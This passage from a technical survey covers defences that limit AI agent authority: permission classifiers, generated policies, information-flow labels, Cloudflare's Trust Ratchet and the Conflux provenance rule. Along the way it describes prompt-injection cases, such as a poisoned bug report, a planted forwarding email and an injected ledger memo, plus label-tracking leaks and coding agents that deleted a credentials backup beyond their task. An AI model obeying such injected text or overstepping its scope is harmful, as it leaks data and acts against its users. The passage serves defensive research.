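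But these percentages count every permission removed, including necessary ones, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The classifier removed at least one necessary permission from 21% of the test tasks, and adding the role limits raised this to 23%. The role limits improved the score only slightly, and the entire improvement came from two tasks that each lost a permission they needed.

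Before running the experiments, Noyan set two requirements for deployment. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a necessary permission, and precision, the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, should average at least 0.90 across the permissions. No setting met both. The recommended setting had a precision of 0.915, but 21% of tasks lost a necessary permission. With a sample of 100 tasks, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 14% to 30%, so chance is unlikely to explain the failure. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan gave six worked examples, took a necessary permission from only 11% of tasks, but its precision was 0.84. If the manufacturer had 10,000 runs a month and the same 21% rate, 2,100 of them would fail or wait for a person.

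Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to the permissions rather than the classifier. The permission to read databases, which covers data of very different sensitivity, accounted for 34% of the weighted excess. When a fixed allowlist replaced the classifier's decision about external email, precision rose to 0.940 and the share of tasks that lost a necessary permission fell to 18%.

Noyan also tried banning risky combinations, such as reading an uploaded file and making web requests in the same task. With the classifier, the bans had no effect because it never granted a banned pair. Without it, they reduced exposure in three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. A task that used only one half of a banned pair could be blocked because its department's list contained both. Noyan suggests blocking a run only when it tries to use the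 second half, but did not test this.

All 600 prompts describe legitimate work, but an attacker who can influence the description can defeat the classifier without any technical trick. For example, a developer might paste a customer's bug report into the request, and the report might end with "the fix must go out as a new package today". The classifier predicts what the described task needs, and this one does need permission to publish a package, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would grant it. Noyan acknowledges this weakness, and a larger model or more training data would not remove it.

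The rest of the intersection limits the damage. In the earlier example, the developer and the agent service could both publish packages, so the poisoned report adds that permission. However persuasive it is, it can't add access to the production logs or the build pipeline, because the developer lacks access to one and the service lacks access to the other.

### A policy generated for the occasion

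A language model can write more detailed limits than a choice among 15 permissions. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a model writes a new policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tool documentation and any other context the developers trust, such as the user's name and the list of email addresses. It doesn't receive the contents of emails or files, where an attacker could leave instructions. Ordinary code then checks each of the agent's actions against the policy, and if it blocks one, it gives the agent the reason written in the policy.

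In one example, a user named Alice asks an agent to answer urgent work emails. The generated policy lets the agent send an email only if it is from Alice, goes to a company address, and has "urgent" in the subject line. The policy forbids deleting email. Developers can ask the user to approve such a policy before the run begins.

The policies use regular expressions (patterns for matching text), which are easy to get wrong. For example, a pattern that matches any address containing the company's domain would also accept a stranger's longer domain that starts the same way. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler language could replace regular expressions.

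They tested Conseca on 20 office tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that is now old, and averaged five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Fixed: no changes to anything | 0.0 | yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |

The security result rests on one planted email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorize email. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This distinction is sensible, and a fixed rule about forwarding would have missed it. However, a single attack is little evidence of how well Conseca would resist a determined attacker.

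Hiding untrusted text from the policy writer can also hide information it needs. If a user says "carry out the tasks in my manager's email", the writer can't determine which actions to allow without reading the email. It may also misunderstand what the user wants. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the design assumes the policy writer is safe, and that a compromised agent could plan its way around the policy. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark, AuthBench, in which coding agents often both omit necessary permissions and include unnecessary ones.

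In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026), a language model drafts short-lived permissions and ordinary code validates them. These permissions can only narrow what the user may already do, so if the model drafts them too broadly, the user's own permissions still set the limit, as with the intersection. Google's coding agent Gemini CLI includes Conseca as an option, off by default.

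### Beyond Zero and live judgement

Google has proposed determining much of an agent's authority while the agent is working. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a system that checks every action a person or agent takes on each document or record. Google's earlier model, BeyondCorp, mainly checked whether someone could access an application.

Valente and Zalewski describe a "floor" of fixed rules that sets the minimum security at all times. Above it, a dynamic layer they call the "ceiling" uses AI to make decisions based on who is acting, their assigned work, the sensitivity of the data and their recent actions. Unlike an authority ceiling, this layer can change its decisions during a run. To keep delays short, AI works out many of the facts it needs in advance, such as the sensitivity of a document or the customers assigned to an employee. Fast checks use these facts at the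 moment of access, while slower analysis looks for patterns, such as a person opening 500% more files than their colleagues.

The system can allow an action, deny it or issue a challenge. A challenge asks for more evidence, which can be a written justification, a touch of a physical security key, a selfie or a manager's approval. A containment is more severe and revokes some or all of the person's or agent's access. Passing a challenge lifts some containments, while others last until the security team has interviewed the person and their manager.

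Valente and Zalewski illustrate this with SalesGenie, an imaginary agent that has permission to read sales reports but tries to open a highly sensitive strategic planning document.

1. The BeyondCorp check passes, because the agent and the person who prompted it both have valid identities and access to sales reports.
2. Beyond Zero finds that the person handles only financial services accounts in the Northeast and has recently tried to open other material unrelated to their work.
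3. The document is Highly Confidential, and normally only the strategy and finance teams use it. A policy requires a valid work assignment for such data, and the person has none.
4. The person receives two challenges. They have to confirm that they intended the agent's action, then get approval from the team that owns the document.
5. The person fails the challenges, a slower analysis of their recent activity finds signs of data theft, and the system contains them.

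The rule that interrupts SalesGenie is fixed. AI supplies the facts that the rule tests and investigates afterwards. A simple intersection would also have stopped the agent, since a list that covers sales reports doesn't include strategic plans. The dynamic layer adds a way for someone with a legitimate reason to get access, and a chance to notice that several odd requests form a pattern.

The paper reports no measurements, so readers can't tell how often the system stops abuse or interrupts honest work. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) says that Google's early internal deployments are improving detection of access abuse, but gives no figures. InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, who calls the paper "aspirational" and notes that Google hasn't built all the components.

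### Fixed limits or live judgement

People can inspect a fixed limit before a run starts, and nothing the system reads during the run can change it. Live judgement can account for circumstances nobody foresaw, but text can mislead it. Companies still have a practical reason to automate that judgement, because people approve nearly every request. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts in its coding agent. The automated checker Anthropic built in response missed 17% of a set of 52 overeager actions.

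The best available evidence on live judgement comes from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which studied three coding agents on 128 routine tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. Each agent had a checker, a language model that approves or blocks the agent's actions. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions outside the intended scope. Stronger checkers from the same companies gave no real improvement. One appeared to do better, but only because it refused to give a verdict and the product treated each refusal as a block.

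Most of the errors came from missing information. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. In one task, a user asked to have old files deleted from a range of tickets, but the answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, a limit not stated in the request. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope and submitted the same actions again.

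| Coding agent | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With scope stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents repeated the full tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The sentences stating the scope came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than a busy developer would write, and the study did not include adaptive attackers. Still, the result suggests that stating the limits matters more than using a more capable checker.

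Once someone has stated the limits, a program can often enforce them without any judgement. A typical added sentence allowed the deletion only of files that were in the development environment and belonged to a particular user and component, and a program could check all three conditions against a company's records. A program would also be stricter than Codex's checker, which, even with the scope stated, approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorized, usually because the action seemed small or reversible.

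Checkers may need the output of earlier commands to judge an action, but that output can also contain prompt injections. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier command. Checkers that were told the scope but not shown that output approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they were shown it. A program that looks up the job's owner directly in the company's records can get the name without reading the surrounding text.

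Live judgement is most useful where the fixed limits are correct but too coarse. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a request to tidy a folder that held two junk files, some project files and an old backup of passwords and other credentials. Three of four coding agents deleted the backup. Permission to delete files in that folder was reasonable for the task, and a template would probably have included it. A checker that recognized the backup could have asked for confirmation before it was deleted.

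The two approaches work best together if the live checker can only refuse an action or ask for confirmation. Fooling the checker then lets the run use, at most, the full authority its ceiling allows. Beyond Zero mostly follows this pattern, but Valente and Zalewski also envision skipping some security checks when a person's behavior looks normal. An attacker who imitates that person's routine would then face fewer checks.

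A run will sometimes need a permission that its ceiling leaves out, as a fifth of Noyan's test tasks did. Having a person approve a fresh run with a wider ceiling is safer than widening the ceiling mid-run. The current run may already have read a stranger's text, and the request for more authority may have come from that text.

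## Reducing authority after exposure to data

An organization sets a run's authority ceiling before it knows what the run will read. If the model reads secret data, a later action may leak it, and if the model reads text from an unreliable source, that text may steer its actions. Permissions that were reasonable at the start can then become dangerous, so the organization may want to withdraw some of them partway through the run.

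### Rules from the 1970s

Computer scientists worked out rules for both dangers long before language models existed. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's model, developed for the US Air Force, protects secrecy by giving every file a level, such as Confidential or Secret, and every user a clearance. A program working for a user may read a file only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the file's level. While it has access to that file, it may write only to files at the same level or higher. The usual summary is "no read up, no write down". The ban on writing down exists because a program allowed to read a secret might still copy it somewhere public, by mistake or because someone has tampered with the program.

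Kenneth Biba (1977) addressed reliability, which security researchers call integrity. Under Biba's low-water mark rule, a program may read anything, but its own level then falls to that of the least reliable thing it has read:

new level = min(current level, level of the document).

When an AI run reads data less trusted than its current level, it falls to the level of that data and may change only things at or below its new level. Suppose a manufacturer rates its written policies 3, staff notes and the ledger 2, and outside text 1. A reconciliation run that starts at 3 and reads a clerk's note falls to 2, so it can still correct the ledger. If it then reads a supplier's invoice, it falls to 1 and can only write a proposal for someone else to check.

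A single scale can't express that a document is for purchasing but not engineering. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) covers such cases with more general labels. A label records the sensitivity or reliability of data and stays with the data as it moves. Any two labels have a join, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Anything derived from two sources gets the join of their labels, and data may move only to places whose labels are at least as strict as its own. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes the equivalent goal for AI agents as keeping unreliable data from influencing privileged tool calls, even when the text looks harmless.

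### One run reads two documents

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that labels data by who may read it and whether its source is trusted. The example below applies this method to invented documents from the manufacturer.

| | Who may read it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger extract | Controller, accounts clerk, auditor | Trusted |
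| Supplier's invoice | Accounts clerk, auditor, buyer | Untrusted |
| Anything the run writes after reading both | Accounts clerk, auditor | Untrusted |

When a run combines two documents, only people allowed to read both may read the result, and one untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted. A label could also list everyone who might have written the material, so that the run keeps only the rights they all share.

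Two checks then apply to the run's actions. The run may send messages only to people on the label's list, so it can write to the clerk but not to the buyer. It may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if all the data that influenced the decision has a trusted label, so it can't pay the invoice. The company needs both checks because, with only the check on recipients, a hidden instruction in the invoice could still trigger a payment, even though it couldn't send the ledger to a stranger.

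The run's output gets the joined label even if the model used only one of the documents. Nobody can reliably trace which parts of a model's input influenced its answer, so Costa and colleagues assume all of them did.

### The Agent Access Model

Cloudflare's Agent Access Model (August 2026) withdraws permissions from the whole run. Its main mechanism is the Trust Ratchet, which removes permissions when a run encounters data that the policy lists as protected. Like a mechanical ratchet, it moves in only one direction. Cloudflare's example is a nightly reconciliation much like the manufacturer's:

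1. The scheduler starts the run under a ceiling that lasts ten minutes. The run may fetch a settlement report from the company's payment processor, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor, and post a summary to one finance channel.
2. The run requests the report. The policy lists it as protected, so the harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, receives the report but doesn't show it to the model yet.
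3. The ratchet moves to a restricted state. The run loses its connections to the processor, including the one for support cases, and keeps only the ledgers and the summary.
4. When every enforcement point has confirmed the change, the harness releases the report. The model reads it and then the ledgers.
5. A memo in one ledger contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The model tries to do so, and the harness refuses. The network separately refuses a direct connection to the same destination.

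The original ceiling included support cases, so it would not have stopped this attack by itself.

The restrictions were in force when the memo arrived only because the report came first. If the run had read the ledgers while it could still open a support case, the memo could have led it to send their contents to the processor. A company should therefore list the ledgers as protected too, or enforce the run's reading order.

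### Why lost authority returns only in a new task

Cloudflare doesn't let anyone restore the lost permissions during the run, even with a manager's approval. Restoring them would be as risky as widening a ceiling mid-run, because the report and the injected memo are still in the model's context.

Work that needs a permission the run has lost has to start as a new task with a fresh context. If someone gives the new task the protected report, or notes based on it, the task starts in the restricted state unless an authorized step has lowered the classification. A task with inputs of unknown origin, such as restored memory, starts restricted or doesn't start at all. Without these rules, a run could regain its authority by passing notes to a new task. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that resetting an agent before changing its permissions is secure but makes it less useful, because it loses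 what it learned earlier.

Changing state is difficult when sub-agents work in parallel. Suppose one sub-agent fetches the report while another is filling in a support case. If the harness releases the report before it closes the second sub-agent's connection, the data could leave through that connection almost immediately. Cloudflare therefore applies one state to the entire run and processes changes one at a time. Each component must stop using the old permissions, clear any stored decisions and confirm the new state. The harness cancels or finishes old work, and the network closes or rechecks open connections. If any confirmation is missing, the harness withholds the report.

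This approach is safe, but one faulty component can stop the whole reconciliation. The approach can also add delay, because when the sensitivity of a response depends on its contents, the harness has to hold the entire response until the check is complete.

### What can still leak

The run in Cloudflare's example can post only a status and some totals, with no free text. Data can still escape if an attacker has compromised the approved destination, if the output format allows too much, or if a route bypasses the enforcement points. A model could even put a ten-digit account number where a total belongs, unless other software recalculates the total. Cloudflare leaves open how a shared agent should serve people with different rights, and it publishes no measurements of how much legitimate work the ratchet blocks.

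An agent can reveal a secret through its actions without stating it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an outsider who asks an agent to clean up a shared page that mixes genuine and invented records about someone. The agent refuses to delete the genuine records, so the outsider learns which ones they are. This attack and two similar ones extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the protected items from agents whose instructions contained a strict consent procedure.

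Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, labels records according to who owns them and checks every write outside the agent. It reduced leakage to between 0% and 3.3% across their tests and completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. It relies partly on a separate language model, which compares each proposed output with the protected records. The researchers did not test it against prompt injection.

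### Labels on each value

The Trust Ratchet restricts every later step of a run, including steps that don't use the protected data. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), labels each value separately. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates it with a user who wants to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder:

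1. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program to get the email, extract the address and send the reminder.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
3. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. The address came from the email, so it is as untrustworthy as the email.
4. Before the program sends the reminder, the interpreter checks the address against a policy. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, the user can be the one to decide.

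An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. It can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address, which the check in step 4 is meant to catch. Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023, but his version didn't track individual values, so it was open to that attack. Someone still has to write and maintain the policies, and users who receive too many questions may start approving everything.

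Microsoft's Fides, built by Costa and colleagues, gives the planning model more freedom. It replaces untrusted values with variable names, which the planner can pass to tools without reading the contents. If the planner has to see the contents, it can open the variable, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, which applies Biba's low-water mark rule to a conversation.

Fides also has a less drastic option, in which the planner sends a quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers. For example, whether any new email requests a meeting can be answered with yes or no. One word is too short to contain an injected instruction, so a policy could allow the planner to create the calendar event afterwards. An attacker could still cause the wrong answer but not choose a different action.

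Neither system prevents every leak. Fides tracks data that the agent copies, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choices. If the manufacturer's agent contacts a lender only when the ledger shows a shortfall, the lender learns of the shortfall simply by receiving a message. Costa and colleagues accept this because the stricter alternative would block almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything secret.

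*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also describes gaps in CaMeL's tracking. A program can set a variable to "rich" and change it only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop outside its label tracking. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and 34 such facts are enough to identify any ten-digit account number.

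### Do labels spread until nothing useful is allowed?

A common objection is that a long run will end up with almost no authority, because labels become stricter as the run reads more. If one document in 10 contains untrusted text, a run that picks documents at random has a 35% chance of still being trusted after 10 documents and 12% after 20.

Costa and colleagues' results on AgentDojo support the objection, at least for the simplest design. AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging applications. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, completed when they were not under attack.

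| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| One label for everything read | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The agent lost most of its ability to do banking and messaging tasks when the whole conversation had one label. Fides restored some of that ability by keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context. It did worse on travel tasks, where the policies permitted most actions anyway and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks.

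The checks provided security. Without them, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against Fides. With the checks, the researchers counted no successful injections against either agent, after excluding cases that the benchmark had misjudged or that the policies permitted.

Newer results from much of the same team supersede these. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built Prudentia on top of Fides. Prudentia gives the planner the labels and policies, so it can choose steps that the checks will allow. Before opening an untrusted variable, the planner is also supposed to explain why it needs to.

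A user can endorse a piece of text, marking it as trusted, instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a colleague's email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But if an attacker had slipped an eleventh item into the list, the endorsement would cover that item too.

Kolluri and colleagues tested these agents with GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. In the table, the ordinary agent needs approval for every consequential action, while the other two need it only when an action fails a label check.

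| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed about as many tasks without any approvals as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. Earlier studies compared protected agents that could not ask for approval with unprotected agents that did not need it. Kolluri and colleagues consider this comparison misleading, because many real agents ask people to approve consequential actions. An organization that already requires such approvals could therefore save its staff time by adding labels.

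The gain depends on the model. With GPT-4o and no approvals, Prudentia completed fewer tasks than Fides (42.5% versus 50.3%). Prudentia also uses more computation. An office task with GPT-4o cost an estimated 3.9 cents under Prudentia and 1.0 cents under the simple one-label design.

Recent results for CaMeL are less encouraging. Garby and colleagues reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. CaMeL completed 66.7% of the tasks without policy checks and 37.5% with them. There are only 16 banking tasks, so both figures have margins of error above 20 percentage points. Banking is also a hard case because nearly half of its tasks require the agent to read data before it can decide what to do.

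CaMeL has major drawbacks with small models too. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested it in November 2026 on 15 open models, 13 of which have 12 billion parameters or fewer. CaMeL completed 24.9% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 59.4% for undefended agents, and processed more than three times as much text. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. Many tasks failed because the planning model could not write a working program, which happened in 68% of one model's attempts. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that developers also have to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planner writes its program before it sees any results.

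Higher scores are possible with weaker guarantees. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) uses an automated search to design protections for a particular model and type of work. The resulting agent completed 82.8% of AgentDojo tasks, twice as many as CaMeL, and no attacks succeeded. However, this test result cannot rule out attacks that the search never encountered. On another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Agent, 7.4% of indirect injections succeeded against protections designed this way, compared with more than 31% against CaMeL, so CaMeL's security on AgentDojo doesn't necessarily carry over to other benchmarks either.

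AgentDojo may also be too easy. On *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more dynamic tasks, an agent with the best defense completed 53.4% of tasks, compared with about 80% on AgentDojo.

The objection is therefore strong against a single label for everything a run reads, but much weaker if the system hides untrusted text, restricts answers to a few options and lets people endorse sources. It remains strong for tasks in which the agent is supposed to follow a document's instructions. Garby and colleagues' agent can include endorsements in its plan before it reads any outside data. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and pay as instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsements, the attack fails, but the agent also can't pay a genuine bill from the file.

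A label records where an instruction came from, so it can't distinguish a genuine payment request from a forged one in the same file. For the manufacturer, a better check is to compare each invoice with the purchase order and the supplier's bank details in its own records. Outsiders can't edit those records, as long as nobody updates them from the invoices.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

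A company without label tracking can use a simpler rule. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker needs all three to steal data through prompt injection, because the agent has to read the injected text, have access to the private data and be able to send it out.

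Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this to other kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, a session may have no more than two of these properties unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

A session can also switch from one pair to another. For example, an agent could search the web freely, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens internal records. This is a simple version of the Trust Ratchet.

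The manufacturer's workflows show how the two rules differ.

| Workflow | Untrusted input | Private data | Outside communication | Changes it can make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger reconciliation | Suppliers' invoices | Ledger, bank statements | None | Ledger corrections |
| Customer support | Customers' messages | Account records | Replies to customers | Refunds |
| Code changes | Bug reports, outside documentation | Source code | None, if the network is closed | Code |
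| Price negotiation | Supplier's offers | Highest acceptable price | Offers to the supplier | Agreements |

Willison's rule flags only the support and negotiation workflows. It allows unsupervised reconciliation, even though a hidden instruction in an invoice could corrupt the ledger without any data leaving the company. Meta's rule would flag all four workflows if they made their changes without supervision. For reconciliation, the company could comply with Meta's rule by letting the model only propose corrections, which is the same limit the expected-loss calculation produced.

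Both rules can be too strict. A customer's question about a late order meets all three conditions in Willison's rule, but the private data may be the customer's own order record. If the run can open only that customer's records and reply only to that customer, an injected message can't expose anyone else's data. Reader labels would permit the reply because the customer is allowed to read the record. Without such labels, a person would have to approve every answer, and the high approval rates for permission prompts suggest that reviewers soon become careless. In the negotiation, the company could keep its top price out of the run and have the enforcement point reject offers above it. It would have to limit the number of attempts, since repeated rejections would reveal the price.

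Meta's rule also doesn't prevent several harms. A session with untrusted input and private data, but no power to act, can still produce a misleading summary. If text in an invoice makes the model describe an overdue debt as settled, a manager may act on the false report. Even without an attacker, a session with only trusted inputs could delete the wrong records by mistake. Meta lists misinformation and agents' mistakes among the problems its rule doesn't solve, and treats the rule as an addition to least privilege.

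The rule also applies to only one session at a time, but data can move between sessions. Suppose one session reads a supplier's email and the ledger, then saves a note. The next day, another session reads the note and writes to the supplier. If the company trusts the note because its own system wrote it, each session appears to have only two of the three properties. Together, however, the sessions could allow text in the supplier's email to cause ledger data to be sent out. The company can prevent this by storing the note with its labels and applying the corresponding restrictions from the start of any session that reads it.

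## Limiting trust by the parties involved

A run's authority should also depend on who it works for and who it talks to. A team assistant may take instructions from several principals with different rights, so the company has to decide whose rights apply. A negotiating agent works for one principal while talking to a counterparty who would profit from that principal's secrets. A firm that uses one model for competing clients has to stop each client's information from reaching the others.

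### Several principals with different rights

Suppose the manufacturer adds its model to a chat channel that finance and engineering share. Anyone in the channel can give the model instructions, but only finance staff may see payroll and only engineers may change code.

AI developers train their models to rank the parties they deal with. OpenAI's Model Spec puts OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds an application, then the user's. It gives text in documents and tool outputs no authority by default. Anthropic's constitution also gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, then to users. This order isn't strict, because an operator may restrict what the model does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. Neither ranking does much to distinguish the finance clerk from the engineer in the shared channel, because both are users.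 The company can describe their rights in its instructions, but it then depends on the model to apply them.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well 26 models do this. In one scenario of its benchmark, Muses-Bench, the model guards a resource such as a salary database, and some users try to gain access by faking authorization or playing a role. The privacy score measures how well the model avoids unauthorized disclosure, and the utility score measures how well it serves users who have access.

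| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever leaks private information, but it also turns away or fails many people who are entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, comes closest to both preventing leaks and answering the people it should. Long conversations are harder than short ones. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a test with one question per conversation would have missed most of its leaks. Conflicting requests also cause mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions with 94.2% accuracy when users agreed and 86.8% when they didn't.

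The models' interfaces had no separate roles for different end users, so the researchers had to put everyone's messages into a single user role with names attached. The model could tell people apart only by reading the names in the text.

### Why the model can't settle it alone

In *Conflux*, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) argue that better training can't fully solve this. They compare two runs in which the model sees exactly the same text, including a document that calls for a payment. The document's author is allowed to make payments in the first run but is an attacker in the second. Any fixed rule that depends only on what the model sees must give the same answer both times, so it either allows the attacker's payment or blocks the legitimate one.

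Their argument shows that no such rule can stop every unauthorized action and still allow the authorized ones. Their stated conclusion, that no such rule can guarantee that an unauthorized action never gets through, is too strong, because a rule that refused everything would guarantee it. Adding authors' names to the prompt would distinguish the two runs, but a system outside the model has to supply those names reliably, and the model could still ignore them. A trained ranking of parties doesn't enforce limits any more than an instruction in a prompt does, because it can't supply missing information about who wrote something, and the model may not follow it.

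### The rule in Conflux

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's alternative is to let an action proceed only if every principal who influenced it may take that action. Let DC(e, a) be the set of principals whose writing reached action a in run e, and let P(u, a) mean that the organization's access-control system currently allows principal u to take action a. The system permits a only if

P(u, a) holds for every u in DC(e, a).

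The set of parties includes everyone who wrote something the run has read and everyone who specified an important detail of the action, such as its recipient. If any of these parties is unknown, the system refuses the action.

In the paper's main example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the repair status from a report Ben wrote. Ava chose the task and Ben supplied the status, so both influenced the update.

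| Who may update customer records | Result |
|---|---|
| Ava and Ben | Allowed |
| Only Ava | Refused |
| Only Ben | Refused |

If Ben's report contained a hidden instruction to delete the record, the deletion would go through only if Ava and Ben were both allowed to delete records. The system doesn't need to detect the attack or, like CaMeL, keep Ben's text away from the planning model. However, the rule doesn't stop Ben from misusing rights that he and Ava both have.

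This rule extends the intersection that sets the authority ceiling to cover everyone whose writing reaches the run. It resembles Biba's low-water mark rule, but the system keeps a list of people instead of a single level. The same report can therefore be acceptable for updating records but not for making payments.

Each additional author can only remove permissions, so the order of work matters. If Ava also wants the agent to make a payment that Ben isn't allowed to make, the agent should pay before it opens Ben's report, or read the report in a separate run. If the payment depends on something in the report, no order will work.

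The rule becomes very strict when outsiders write to the agent. In the manufacturer's support workflow, a customer's message influences every refund, and customers have no right to issue refunds, so the rule would block every refund. To avoid this, the company could record in its access-control system that customers may trigger refunds of up to 50 dollars on their own orders, which is roughly what a returns policy already allows. It would have to add such a permission for each action that outsiders should be able to trigger.

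### What the theorem assumes

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that a run following the rule can't take an action that any influencing principal lacks permission for. The proof depends on five assumptions:

1. Every action with an outside effect goes through the check.
2. The provenance records are complete. They cover everything that influenced the model's proposal and name whoever supplied it, and a document made from other documents keeps their authors.
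3. The software applies the rule correctly.
4. The system carries out exactly the action it checked, and rechecks current permissions immediately beforehand.
5. The set of influencing principals is known and isn't empty.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet. If Ava pastes a stranger's text into a new document and the system lists only Ava as the author, the calculation leaves out the stranger. Even accurate authorship records may not be enough. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an attacker who controls a message gateway, delivers a genuine message from a trusted person and withholds a conflicting one. At the manufacturer, a compromised mail filter could deliver a manager's approval of a payment but not the cancellation that followed. The records would name only the manager, although the attacker determined the outcome.

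A company could try to be safe by counting everyone who might have written something. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared this with two other approaches on 351 symbolic cases that didn't involve a language model. Of these, 208 were tasks that an agent could complete safely and 48 were open to abuse.

| Whose permission the system checks | Average number of people | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe actions allowed |
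|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 1.0 | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have contributed | 8.6 | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who verifiably contributed | 3.1 | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

The zeros follow almost directly from how the rule defines an unsafe action. The more useful result is that the rule blocked 35 safe tasks, about one in six, when records were vague, and none when they were authenticated. A company that wants to use this rule should therefore put effort into recording who wrote what.

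There is no evidence yet from runs with real effects. The available AgentDojo runs used small models and only read data, so the rule was never applied to a consequential action. We therefore don't know whether it would block very little office work or a great deal. The theorem also covers only actions such as updating a record, not messages or what an agent may tell someone.

### Shared agents

An agent that works for people with different access rights faces what Cloudflare calls the multiplayer access control problem. Suppose an agent works for both Alice and Bob, but only Alice may see revenue data. The agent summarizes a discussion using a source that only Alice can read, and then Bob asks it a question. Answering from that source would leak its contents to Bob, but using only what both may see would make the agent much less useful to Alice. The agent would also leak data if it saved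 an answer prepared with Alice's access and reused it for Bob.

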